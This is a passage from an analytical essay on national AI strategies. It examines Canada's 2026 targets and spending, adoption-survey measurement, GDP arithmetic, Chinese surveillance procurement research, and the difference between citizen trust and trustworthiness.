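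Brookings also found that democracies paid more attention to ethics and governance than authoritarian countries did. Among democracies, the less technically mature ones, such as New Zealand, Lithuania and Uruguay, were more likely to address these topics. Brookings suggests that these countries are catching up and want legal protection against foreign AI systems. Another, simpler reason may be that countries without large AI companies give up little by writing about strict rules.

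Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who describe strategies as performances, compared those of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and tied it to a vision of their nation's future. These visions help show whom a government wants to influence, but they show little about how it would trade leadership against other aims.

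Governments also borrow from one another's strategies. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland, which published first, set the language that later strategies adopted. Strategies became more alike after 2020, especially in their economic aims. National strategies in Africa closely follow the African Union's regional one, perhaps because some governments have few AI specialists and use the regional text as a model. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, draws ideas for Dutch AI diplomacy from the strategies of leading countries, including Britain and Denmark, but advises the Netherlands to start from its own interests and not simply copy others.

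If later strategies copy earlier ones, the 71 strategies that support research do not show 71 governments choosing it independently. Nearly every government includes that idea, so we learn almost nothing about a particular country from finding it in its strategy. Departures from the usual template are more informative, so the 23 strategies with human rights as a goal are more interesting than the 71 that support research. Copying is difficult to prove, however. Faveri and Bhasin can show when an idea spread, but they acknowledge that the causes remain underexplored, and governments facing the same technology may have reached the same conclusions on their own.

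### Which aims get a number

Governments can copy each other's wording more easily than each other's targets, because a target's figures have to suit the country. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, looked for performance indicators in the strategies of twelve countries while advising on the revision of Brazil's. They searched each strategy for matches to 56 candidate indicators from a Brazilian research centre. Only Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico used indicators systematically. France, India and Britain planned to introduce them, and Australia, China, Chile and the United States did neither.

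The twelve countries were chosen partly for their importance, so they don't represent the world, and the sorting is open to dispute. Pelissari and colleagues found no quantitative metrics in China's 2017 plan, which conflicts with the State Council's figures in yuan for the size of the core AI industry. They may have been looking for measures that a government would monitor regularly. Having many indicators also doesn't ensure that a government can measure progress. Argentina's strategy defined more than 70 without specifying where the data would come from. The finding that few early strategies contained indicators is more secure, since Brookings reached it separately.

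Nine indicators were especially common, covering firms that use AI, the AI skills that employers ask for, patents, papers, researchers, scientific collaborations, postgraduates, postgraduate programmes and programming courses. All nine count activity rather than measure whether AI has improved anyone's life.

This may reflect a preference for growth and research. It may also be because statistical offices already count patents and graduates but have no ready-made figure for fairness. Pelissari and colleagues recommend indicators that are easy to collect and update. Indicators that take extra effort to collect are therefore better evidence of what a government cares about. Mexico's indicators included the number of people from minorities who work in AI and the number of AI projects with a social purpose.

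### Canada's north star and its listed outcomes

*AI for All*, Canada's strategy of June 2026, has enough numbers to test the idea that targets reveal priorities. Trust, the "north star" of the Government of Canada, also comes first among the guiding principles in the Prime Minister's announcement. The strategy lists eleven outcomes. Here are the ones with figures for their results, followed by two aims without any:

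| Aim | Starting point | Figure to reach | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 12% | 60% | 2034 |
| New jobs through AI adoption | None | Up to 250,000 | 2031 |
| AI-related jobs and placements for young people | None | Up to 90,000 | 2031 |
| Rise in GDP from labour productivity | None | 3%, or nearly $200 billion | None |
| Students who receive AI literacy training | None | 1 million | None |
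| Schoolteachers who receive AI training | About half the target | More than 3,000 | None |
| Protection from AI risks and online harms | None | None | None |
| Trust in AI (discussed outside the list) | 42nd of 47 countries | None | None |

Only the adoption target has a starting point, a figure and a date, so it is the only one that an outsider could check with much confidence. "Up to 250,000" jobs is a ceiling, so the government would technically meet it by helping to create far fewer. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government projects "over 250,000" jobs by the same year, which is a floor. The announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada gives the figure as 250,000, with no qualifier. Officials would probably have settled on one version if they had expected anyone to hold them to the number.

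Canada's strategy gives a baseline for public trust in AI but no level to reach. It cites an international survey that places Canada near the bottom of 47 countries, and reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society while 36% think it harmful. The strategy plans to build trust through measures including new laws on privacy and online safety, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, but it sets no targets for judging whether these measures succeed.

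Difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain the gap, because the government included survey figures in the document. Pelissari and colleagues also found "Public Sentiment of AI" among Canada's earlier indicators, but the new strategy has no target for it.

That favours the other explanation, that the government sees trust mainly as a means to adoption. It writes that "Trust makes adoption possible" and describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints". A binding constraint is one that currently limits progress on an objective, which gives a reason to loosen it, but only for the sake of that objective. Read this way, trust matters a great deal in the strategy, but adoption is closer to being the objective.

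A government might have good reasons not to set a target for trust. It has more control over subsidies than over public opinion, and might reasonably avoid promising something it can't deliver. A target could also tempt officials to run advertising campaigns instead of making AI safer. The lack of a target therefore doesn't prove that a government gives trust little weight, but it does mean that officials will face more pressure over adoption than over trust, whatever ministers privately want.

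A later announcement shows how loosely some targets connect to results. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reported in September that free courses would be aimed at up to one million students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. In June the target for teachers had been 3,000. Part of the increase may come from a change in what counts as training, since the June strategy described educators with AI learning kits in their classrooms and the September plan consisted of free courses. The $13 million comes to about $12 for each person the courses are meant to reach. A sixteenfold increase in a target is weak evidence about priorities if the government can reach the new figure by counting a cheaper kind of training.

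### Where Canada's new money goes

Spending should be better evidence, because every dollar has another possible use. Adding up the new sums that the Government of Canada names in *AI for All* gives about $2.36 billion in Canadian dollars:

| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for small and medium-sized firms | 700 | 30% |
| Adoption and commercialisation of AI, through regional agencies | 500 | 21% |
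| Investment in promising AI companies | 500 | 21% |
| Health projects and health data | 400 | 17% |
| Turning research at the national AI institutes into businesses | 130 | 6% |
| Digital skills for young people, and creative industries | 80 | 3% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2% |

The total is close to the one in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). The health figure may count $200 million twice, because the strategy's health mission could include its two health-data projects. Removing the $200 million would change the other shares by less than three percentage points.

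More than three quarters of the money supports firms. The only item that is mainly about safety gets 2%, which the Canadian business publication The Logic calls "a small boost to AI safety research". Computing for small firms gets fourteen times as much, so in the simple budget model its weight multiplied by its believed effectiveness would also be fourteen times as large.

A safety institute mostly pays researchers and might struggle to spend $700 million well, so the difference in funding doesn't mean that the government cares fourteen times more about computing. More importantly, governments pursue some aims mainly through law. A privacy act costs the treasury very little, although it may cost companies a lot, so budget shares understate how much a government cares about privacy.

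The laws would be better evidence, especially if the government accepted slower adoption in return for stronger protection. But the strategy came out before them, and Riehl noted that it gave no details of the new privacy and online-safety rules, which Prime Minister Mark Carney promised for the following weeks. According to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, Conservatives and independent experts called the whole document "very short on details".

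A second difficulty is that announced money isn't always new. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers who face questions in parliament, the 2025 budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, of which $800 million had already been set aside. The same budget proposed $4.5 million a year for Statistics Canada's programme to measure AI and technology, all of it from existing departmental funds. *AI for All* relies on this programme to track the effects of AI on society, jobs and the economy. Over five years, public computing would receive about forty times as much money as the measurement programme.

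It is also not always clear what counts as AI spending. Canada's *Budget 2026: Masters of our destiny* (Department of Finance Canada, 2026) proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, along with money for digital regulation and AI governance, as *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) describes a further $1 billion as money for adopting AI in government departments. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) describes the same $1 billion as a fund to speed up IT projects, and notes that the government has given no further details of what it might include.

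If the whole $1 billion is AI spending, it is twice as large as any item in the June strategy except computing for small firms, and the government becomes one of the main beneficiaries of Canada's AI policy. If most of it replaces old payroll systems, we can learn little about AI policy from it. Pringle also reports that the public service is on pace to shrink by 10% by 2029. A government that wanted a cheaper state might buy AI while cutting staff, but different officials could also have made the two plans for different reasons.

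### Safety and defence in other budgets

Britain announced an AI package in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the package's purposes as spreading the opportunities of AI, helping British AI firms to grow and protecting the country from threats. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and £60 million more for a Sovereign AI Fund. Biosecurity and the institute make up 83% of those three items.

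This can't be compared directly with Canada's 2%. Ingham's figures are the headline items of one package, which may contain others, and they leave out what Britain already spends on computing and research. The Canadian table covers all the new money in a strategy. Comparing the two institutes is fairer because they do similar work. Britain's gets £120 million and Canada's gets C$50 million, and a pound is worth more than a Canadian dollar. Britain appears to put more money into testing AI, although the two governments may be spreading these sums over different periods.

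Defence budgets are larger than either. Canada's 2025 budget committed $81.8 billion over five years to the armed forces, including $6.6 billion for the Defence Industrial Strategy, according to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*. The industrial strategy alone is worth nearly three times the new money in *AI for All*. Only part of it will pay for AI, and how much is unclear. Even a modest fraction would make defence one of the larger items in Canada's AI spending, although security is a minor theme in the AI strategy.

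The military dominates the US federal government's AI purchases. A 2024 Brookings analysis, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, examined federal contracts whose descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. Between August 2022 and August 2023, their potential value rose from US$355 million to US$4.56 billion, and the Department of Defense's share rose from 76% to 95%. Potential value is the most a contract could pay if the agency used every option, and agencies had committed only a small part of that sum. One very large contract can therefore change the shares a great deal. The figures are also three years old, a long time in this field.

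Contracts record only what the government buys for its own use, so a 95% share for defence doesn't show that the United States wants AI almost entirely for that purpose. Contracts leave out tax breaks, lighter regulation and other help for the private companies that build most American AI, as well as some measures against rivals. Chatham House describes a strategy that combines heavy investment at home, such as the US$500 billion Stargate project, with restrictions on the supply of advanced chips to "countries of concern". An export ban can cost the treasury almost nothing and still reveal a strong preference, because the government accepts that the country's companies will lose sales.

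### What Chinese local governments bought after unrest

Records of many individual purchases can reveal more than a single year's budget because they show how buying responds to events. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines whether autocratic rule and AI innovation reinforce each other. It uses almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019 in a government procurement database kept by China's Ministry of Finance. The study identifies purchases of facial-recognition technology and matches them by place and date with 9,267 incidents of political unrest between 2014 and 2020. The incidents come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world.

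Beraja and colleagues tracked how local governments' purchases changed within each area over time, allowing for nationwide changes. Comparing areas with more and less unrest would be misleading, because a big, rich city may have both more protests and a bigger police budget. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial recognition for public security, along with more of the high-resolution cameras it depends on.

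Beraja and colleagues next asked whether the technology reduced later unrest. Governments buy more of it where they expect trouble, which could make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore compared how areas responded to weather that makes protests more likely, since police cannot control the weather. Such weather led to less additional unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in areas that had not. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the technology suppresses protest. The evidence also depends on news reports, so if areas with more surveillance also have tighter censorship, the database may be missing some protests there.

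The purchases helped the companies too. AI firms produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than they had before. They developed more products for both commercial customers and the state, and were more likely to export.

The timing of these purchases is evidence about objectives, because a local government that bought facial recognition only to support the AI industry would have no particular reason to buy it just after a protest. The timing also helps separate objectives from beliefs, since officials probably don't revise their whole view of the technology within three months. But a protest might convince them that cameras are more useful than they had thought, and part of the response would then reflect that change in belief rather than a strong wish for control.

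Local officials made these purchases, so the purchases reveal the priorities of local governments more directly than those of the State Council. The two sets of priorities are at least compatible, since the State Council's 2017 plan included social stability as an aim but set no numerical target for it. An observer who looked only at the plan's targets would have missed an aim on which local governments were spending money. It is unknown how much economic growth the officials would give up for stability. They may never have had to choose, because the contracts that helped them control unrest also helped Chinese AI firms grow.

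## Economic growth and AI adoption as measures of success

A government that pursues economic growth through AI relies on four steps. Public support gets more firms to use AI, those firms produce more per hour of work, higher productivity raises gross domestic product (GDP), and higher GDP makes citizens better off. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year, minus the value of the materials and services its producers used up.

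Targets near the end of the chain from AI adoption to economic growth are closer to what citizens care about, but they take longer to show results, and more factors besides policy affect them. Canada's 2026 strategy has a target for adoption, near the beginning of the chain, and a figure for GDP, near the end. The Government of Canada acknowledges that adoption brings benefits only when citizens understand and use the technology.

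### What counts towards an adoption target

In a decision of December 2022, the European Union set a target for at least 75% of its enterprises to take up "one or more" of cloud computing, big data and artificial intelligence by 2030. That target is higher than Canada's 60% by 2034 and has an earlier deadline, but a firm that rents cloud servers and uses no AI counts toward it.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, measures progress with a yearly survey. The European Commission's *DESI 2026 methodological note* (2026) counts an enterprise if it uses AI, buys intermediate or sophisticated cloud services, or performs data analytics. Data analytics replaced big data in 2023 and covers a broader set of technologies, so the target became easier to reach although the law stayed the same. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* reports that 52.7% of EU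 enterprises paid for cloud services in 2025, but the figure falls to 46.7% without basic services, which don't count toward the target.

That lower figure comes from the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), which puts data analytics at 39.9% and AI at nearly 20%. The combined rate would be 46.7% if every firm that used AI or data analytics also bought cloud services, and higher if some did not, so the EU is at most 28 percentage points from its target.

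Yet the Digital Decade Board, an expert group that advises the Commission, compares the 75% target with the uptake of AI alone. Its *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026) describes AI uptake as lagging, at 19.9%. To reach 75% by 2030, AI uptake in the EU would have to rise 11 points a year. It rose 6.5 points in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The Board also recommends measuring how much people and firms use digital systems, not only whether they have installed them. The 2022 decision called for a review of the targets by 30 June 2026, and the Commission now plans one for 2027.

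Canada's target covers AI alone, but the Government of Canada words it in two ways. In its list of outcomes, it promises to increase adoption "from 12 percent today to 60 percent by 2034", and elsewhere it writes that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools" by then. The 12% comes from a survey in which Statistics Canada asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. A shopkeeper who drafts emails with a chatbot has adopted an AI tool but might reasonably answer no to that question.

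The 12% figure was also out of date. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) pointed out in *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons* that Statistics Canada had published a newer one days before the strategy came out. Its *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026), released on 27 May, put adoption at 19.2%. Firms had thus covered about 15% of the distance from 12% to 60% before the government announced the target. Geist allows that officials may have used the best data they had while drafting, but the older number made a stronger case that Canada needed new programmes.

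### How much depends on the question

In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed one phrase in its survey of businesses. The survey had asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

Firms' use of AI had hardly changed in those few weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that already used AI for marketing, administration or finance, uses the old question did not cover. The seven-point jump is as large as Canada's growth in adoption between 2025 and 2026.

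The surveys behind the best-known adoption rates differ in several ways at once:

| Who measures | What counts as using AI | Share that does |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, until October 2025 | Producing goods or services, in the last two weeks | About 10% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, since November 2025 | Any business function, in the last two weeks | 17–20% |
| Statistics Canada, spring 2026 | Producing goods or delivering services, in the past 12 months | 19.2% |
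| Eurostat, 2025 | Any of eight technologies, for any purpose, in firms with at least 10 employees | 19.95% |
| Canadian Federation of Independent Business | Generative AI, at least occasionally | 45% |
| KPMG, a consultancy, in Canada | AI in some form, according to business leaders | 93% |

The range for the current American question comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and Geist collected the last two figures. Official statisticians on both sides of the Atlantic report adoption rates near 20%, but they count different things.

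Eurostat's broad question greatly raises its measure of AI adoption. Among European firms, use of AI for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this ratio to the United States, where about 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% would report using it for any purpose. The reworded American question found only half that share. The economists suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from Eurostat's list of eight named technologies, because a manager who says the firm doesn't use "AI" may still report using speech recognition.

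If Statistics Canada changed its wording as the Census Bureau did, and its rate rose in the same proportion, the rate would go from 19.2% to about 33%. That would close a third of the gap to the target without any firm changing what it does.

Canada is about to change how it measures AI adoption. Geist reports that the survey behind the 12% and 19.2% figures is on Statistics Canada's list of discontinued programmes. Its successor, TechStat, will start publishing business statistics in 2027, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). Unless the agency runs the old and new questions side by side for a while, nobody will be able to tell how much of any jump in 2027 is real. The government could avoid this problem by stating now which question the 60% refers to.

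International comparisons have similar mismatches. The Government of Canada compared an 8% adoption rate among Canadian small and medium-sized firms with rates of 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29 to 42% in the Nordic countries. Geist notes that the European rates also include large firms, which use AI more. He also objects that Canada counts businesses with one to four employees and Eurostat does not. The second objection is now weaker, because 19.9% of those Canadian businesses reported using AI in 2026, slightly more than the national average.

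### Does public support raise adoption?

None of these surveys can show what public money achieves. Canada's adoption rate tripled before the new strategy began, from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in spring 2026. Earlier federal programmes may have helped, but adoption grew quickly elsewhere too. The EU's rate rose by almost half in 2025. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the US rate rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, measured with the narrow question throughout. Adoption rose at a similar pace under very different policies, so better and cheaper AI tools are a more likely cause than any one government's support.

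Canada now needs to gain 5.1 points a year to reach 60% by 2034. It gained 7 points last year, a rate that would reach the target in early 2032. Firms' plans also suggest further growth. In the third quarter of 2026, 25.2% of businesses planned to use AI within a year, up from 14.5% a year before, according to HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*. Such plans have been fairly reliable so far. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that American adoption in mid-2025 matched firms' expectations at the start of that year, and in Canada actual use has exceeded plans.

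Extending a straight line is a crude way to forecast, though, and other forecasts are less optimistic. According to *AI Adoption in Canada Could Reach 48% by 2036*, from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, 48% of Canadian enterprises will adopt AI within a decade if it spreads as the internet and computers did and its capabilities keep growing. The institute's estimates for the G7 countries range from 13% to 63%, so Canada's target for 2034 is near the top of that range.

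Adoption may also have a ceiling. In the spring 2026 survey, 40% of Canadian businesses answered that AI is not relevant to them. Unless some of them change their minds, the government can reach its 60% target only if every other business adopts AI. The share was slightly higher in the third quarter. HRD reports that 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI and that 79.1% of these, or about 42% of all businesses, called it irrelevant to what they produce.

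Geist takes these answers as evidence against the government's diagnosis that low literacy and low trust hold adoption back. Only 13.4% of businesses named cybersecurity or privacy concerns as a barrier, and 10.6% named cost. Use is high where the applications are obvious, such as finance (40.4%), and low in construction (9.2%) and farming (4.5%). The Government of Canada cites a similar figure for firms that consider AI irrelevant but calls this "a translation problem", meaning firms have not yet seen an application that suits them. Some firms probably change their minds, since the share with no plans to use AI fell from 66.7% to 52.7% in one year. But a roofing company that sees no use for AI may be right. In that case, a subsidy that persuades it to buy a tool anyway would raise the adoption rate and waste the money.

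To measure the effect of its support, a government needs to compare, for example, firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. The adoption rate alone could make a programme that did nothing look successful, or one that worked well in a bad year look like a failure. The $500 million for Canada's regional agencies would be enough to pay for such a comparison.

### From adoption to productivity

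A firm that has rebuilt its production around AI and one that tried a chatbot once count equally toward an adoption rate. The National Academies published figures from the American business survey that show most use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in only one to three business functions. Two thirds use it solely to assist with tasks that people still do, and most of those that have replaced tasks with AI have replaced only a small number.

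The adoption rate also counts firms, not workers. In an economy with 99 firms of five people and one firm of a thousand, the rate is 1% if only the large firm adopts AI and 99% if only the small firms do, even though the large firm employs two thirds of the workers. An official who wants the highest rate per dollar would focus on small firms, and Canada's target specifically mentions them. Small firms often lack the money and expertise to start, which is a good reason to help them, but an extra percentage point of adoption among them probably adds less to productivity than the same increase among large firms.

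Raywat Deonandan argues more generally against adoption targets in *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (Canadian Science Policy Centre, 2026). He argues that adoption is an input, and that a business still counts as an adopter if the tool it buys fails. He proposes an independent observatory to measure outcomes. Research Money's *Canada is measuring AI adoption before it measures understanding* makes a related argument that Canada should also ask where AI influences decisions, how organisations check its output, and in which sectors technically correct answers most often turn out to be wrong in practice.

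Individual applications can bring large gains. The Government of Canada cites more than 200 industrial projects by Maya HTT, a Quebec company, that raised the throughput of production lines by 17% on average. In Alberta, an AI note-taker has let emergency physicians see up to 20% more patients per shift. A government promoting AI will pick successful examples, and "up to" describes the best case, but gains of this size are plausible for particular tasks.

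The effect on a whole economy is much smaller because a tool reaches only part of the country's work. As a rough rule, the national gain equals the gain on the affected work multiplied by that work's share of the total. If AI raises output per hour by 17% in 5% of all work, national productivity rises by 0.85%. The Canadian government expects AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year even without its strategy. To produce that growth at Maya HTT's rate of improvement, AI would have to spread to a further 1.8 to 6.5% of the country's work every year. The number of firms that have tried AI does not measure this spread.

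In the C.D. Howe Institute's *From Hype to Output*, Wyonch (2026) expects AI to help with Canada's long productivity slowdown but warns that the gains may come slowly. Wyonch explains that early adopters typically see modest improvements because they are still experimenting and paying for data, training and reorganisation. Most Canadian firms that have adopted AI report little change in employment. In the 2026 survey, 44.4% of them had changed their training or staffing because of AI, which suggests that reorganisation has begun in many of these firms but not in most.

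Two countries with equal AI adoption may get different results. The C.D. Howe Institute estimates that 48% adoption would add 0.9 percentage points to Canada's yearly labour productivity growth, but it expects some other G7 countries with similar or slightly lower adoption to gain more.

### The arithmetic of Canada's 3%

The strategy's figure for growth is a 3% rise in GDP from labour productivity, "representing nearly $200 billion". These numbers do not obviously fit together, since Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion and 3% of that is about $100 billion. The $200 billion could be a total over several years, or refer to a later and much larger economy, but the government does not explain. The strategy also cites an estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year by 2030, which would be nearly 6% of GDP.

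The lack of a date for the 3% matters more than the dollar figure. Suppose that people work the same number of hours, so that a rise in productivity raises GDP by the same percentage. The government's own forecast of what AI will do without the strategy then gives these cumulative gains:

| Years of growth | At 0.3% a year | At 1.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 11.6% |

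Whatever the policy does, Canada could have anywhere from half of the promised 3% to nearly twice that after five years. It would pass 3% in less than three years at the top of the forecast range and in about ten at the bottom. Because the target has no deadline, the government is almost certain to meet it eventually.

The government may mean 3% on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. That would be a more meaningful promise, but nobody could check it from GDP statistics. An extra 3% spread over the eight years to 2034 is about 0.4 points of growth a year. The forecast range is twice as wide, at 0.8 points a year, so an observer couldn't tell whether the strategy had worked or the economy would have grown that much without it.

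A country can also miss its adoption target while exceeding its growth target. If the C.D. Howe Institute's estimate is right, Canada would have 48% adoption in 2036, short of its 60% target. But growth, which matters more to citizens, would be 0.9 points higher each year, adding up to more than 9% in a decade, three times the promised gain.

### What a data centre adds to GDP

Construction is the quickest way for AI to raise GDP, because it counts towards GDP before anyone has used the technology. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which 70 pays for imported chips and 30 for local labour and materials. Investment rises by 100 and imports by 70, so GDP rises by 30. The other 70 is part of the output of the countries that made the chips.

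If a country's spending on such data centres rises by 1% of GDP in one year, it adds 0.3 points to growth, though someone looking only at the investment figures would credit AI with a full point. Estimates of how much AI investment has added to recent American growth differ a great deal, partly because economists treat imported equipment differently. Data centres seem to account for much of that growth until the imported equipment is subtracted, which makes their contribution considerably smaller.

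Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the country builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP is again 30 higher than it would otherwise have been, but the second centre adds nothing to growth because the first raised GDP by the same amount the year before. Construction spending has to rise every year to keep adding to growth.

The Canadian government acknowledges that GPUs, the chips used for AI, are made almost entirely abroad. It expects its partners to provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, with investments in the tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money will leave the country, and the rest will raise GDP in the year of construction whether or not customers use the capacity.

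Once the data centre is running, it adds to GDP by selling its services. Suppose it earns 30 a year after paying for electricity and other supplies. GDP includes all 30. But if the chips last five years, they lose 14 in value each year, so only 16 is left after the owner sets aside enough to replace them. GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract this loss of value, which is unusually fast for AI equipment. If the owner is a foreign company, part of the remaining 16 goes abroad as profit, and GDP does not subtract that either.

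Some of the benefit of public spending goes abroad in a similar way. The European Commission reports an estimate that each euro invested through the digital measures of its pandemic recovery fund will generate €1.50 of output in the EU and €2 worldwide by 2030. A quarter of the gain would therefore fall outside the EU. The estimate comes from an economic model that covers all digital investment, not just AI, so it is better evidence of what the Commission's economists assume about the chain than of whether those assumptions are correct.

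### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay for, and many people use AI without paying. If a woman who used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return now gets equally good help from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 unless she spends the money on something else. She is $300 better off either way. If she had never been able to afford an accountant, the chatbot might be worth even more to her, and GDP would not change.

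GDP would not directly measure the benefits of several promises in Canada's strategy. The government intends to give all post-secondary students access to AI agents and every Canadian free AI training. Statisticians mostly value free public services at what they cost to provide, so an AI agent that costs the state $50 a year adds about $50 to GDP, however much it helps a student and even if the student never uses it.

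St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses a system called CHARTWatch to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. According to a study that the Government of Canada cites, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital began using it. Most people would count that among the best things AI has done in Canada, but it hardly appears in GDP, because a patient's survival does not raise the measured value of the hospital stay. The Alberta scribe is more likely to show up in GDP because it lets doctors see more patients, so a government that judged AI only by GDP would have a reason to prefer the scribe.

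GDP includes some spending that makes nobody better off. If criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and banks respond by spending more on security, that spending can raise GDP, although customers are at best as safe as before. GDP also does not measure who receives the gains, which matters a great deal for social welfare.

### Why governments still use growth targets

The strongest practical argument for GDP is that a ministry would find it hard to manipulate. Statistical offices have calculated it by international rules and published it every quarter for decades. An AI ministry could influence which question appears in a new technology survey, or push cheap tools on small firms, but it could do very little to change GDP except by affecting the economy. The Canadian and European adoption figures are a poor substitute in this respect, since Canada is replacing its survey and the EU has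 already changed what counts as adoption.

Governments can measure adoption sooner than productivity gains. If those gains take years to arrive, as Wyonch expects, a government that waited for them would learn too late that its programmes were reaching nobody. An adoption rate is also a better measure than a count of pilots or grants. Writing in The Straits Times (2026), Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee argue in *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* that pilot projects show effort rather than economic value, and that Singapore should turn its grants into measurable adoption.

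Growth also pays for other aims. If governments collect about 40% of GDP in taxes, a 3% rise in GDP would give Canada's federal, provincial and local governments nearly $40 billion more a year. That could pay for hospitals, schools or the AI Safety Institute, so a minister who cares mainly about welfare could still sensibly pursue growth.

By the same arithmetic, the roughly $2.4 billion of new money in Canada's strategy would pay for itself if it raised GDP by 0.2% for a single year. That is a small increase, and the strategy may well achieve it. But the government's forecast of AI's effect on growth without the strategy is uncertain by 0.8 percentage points a year, so GDP statistics could not show whether the strategy had produced the increase.

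## Citizen trust as a measure of success

A government that cares about more than growth might judge its AI policy by how many citizens trust the technology. Trust is a willingness to depend on something that could let you down. An AI system, or the institution that runs it, is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Acceptance means only that people don't object to a use of AI.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to check claims. A claimant who doubts the software may accept it anyway, because there is no other office to apply to. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that citizens often have to use and pay for public services whether or not they want AI involved. Another claimant may trust the software even though it is full of errors.

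The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues against aiming for more trust. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. O'Neill prefers "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires people to judge who is trustworthy. Refusing to trust AI can also be the right judgement. Dutch authorities used algorithms to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and Danish authorities used them to profile families for signs that a child was vulnerable. According to Laux and colleagues, such systems drew widespread criticism and stopped operating.

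### Three countries with 100 services

A trust score, the number of AI services that citizens trust, does not measure how well they judge which services are reliable. Suppose that 100 services use AI and 60 of them are reliable. Citizens make a mistake when they trust an unreliable service or refuse a reliable one. In Country A they trust all 100 services and make 40 mistakes. In Country B they trust 55 of the reliable services and 5 of the unreliable ones, so they make 10 mistakes. Citizens of Country C also trust 60 services, but they are very bad at judging which ones are reliable.

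| Country | Reliable services trusted (of 60) | Unreliable services trusted (of 40) | Trust score | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 60% | 10 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 60% | 80 |

A ranking by trust would put A first and B and C level. If 60 out of 100 services are reliable, a trust score of 60% could go with any even number of mistakes from 0 to 80.

Counting mistakes treats both kinds as equally bad, which they may not be. If trusting an unreliable service does harm *m* and refusing a reliable one does harm *r*, A's mistakes do 40*m* of harm and B's do 5*m* + 5*r*. A's mistakes do less harm only if *r* is more than seven times *m*. That could happen if the reliable services detect cancer and the unreliable ones recommend films, but it is hard to imagine for services that decide on benefits or jobs.

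### Trust as an aim and as a means

Governments sometimes value trust regardless of how people use AI, as when the European Commission's expert group on AI called it the "bedrock of societies". More often, they want trust because they expect it to increase adoption. The Government of Canada calls trust its strategy's "north star" and writes of Canadians and AI that "To use it, they need to trust it". The European Commission argued in 2020 that a lack of trust was a main factor holding back the uptake of AI.

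A government that wants trust only to increase adoption has a reason to prefer a country whose citizens are willing to use 100 services to one whose citizens are willing to use only 60. It also has little reason to worry about whether citizens trust a tax office they cannot avoid.

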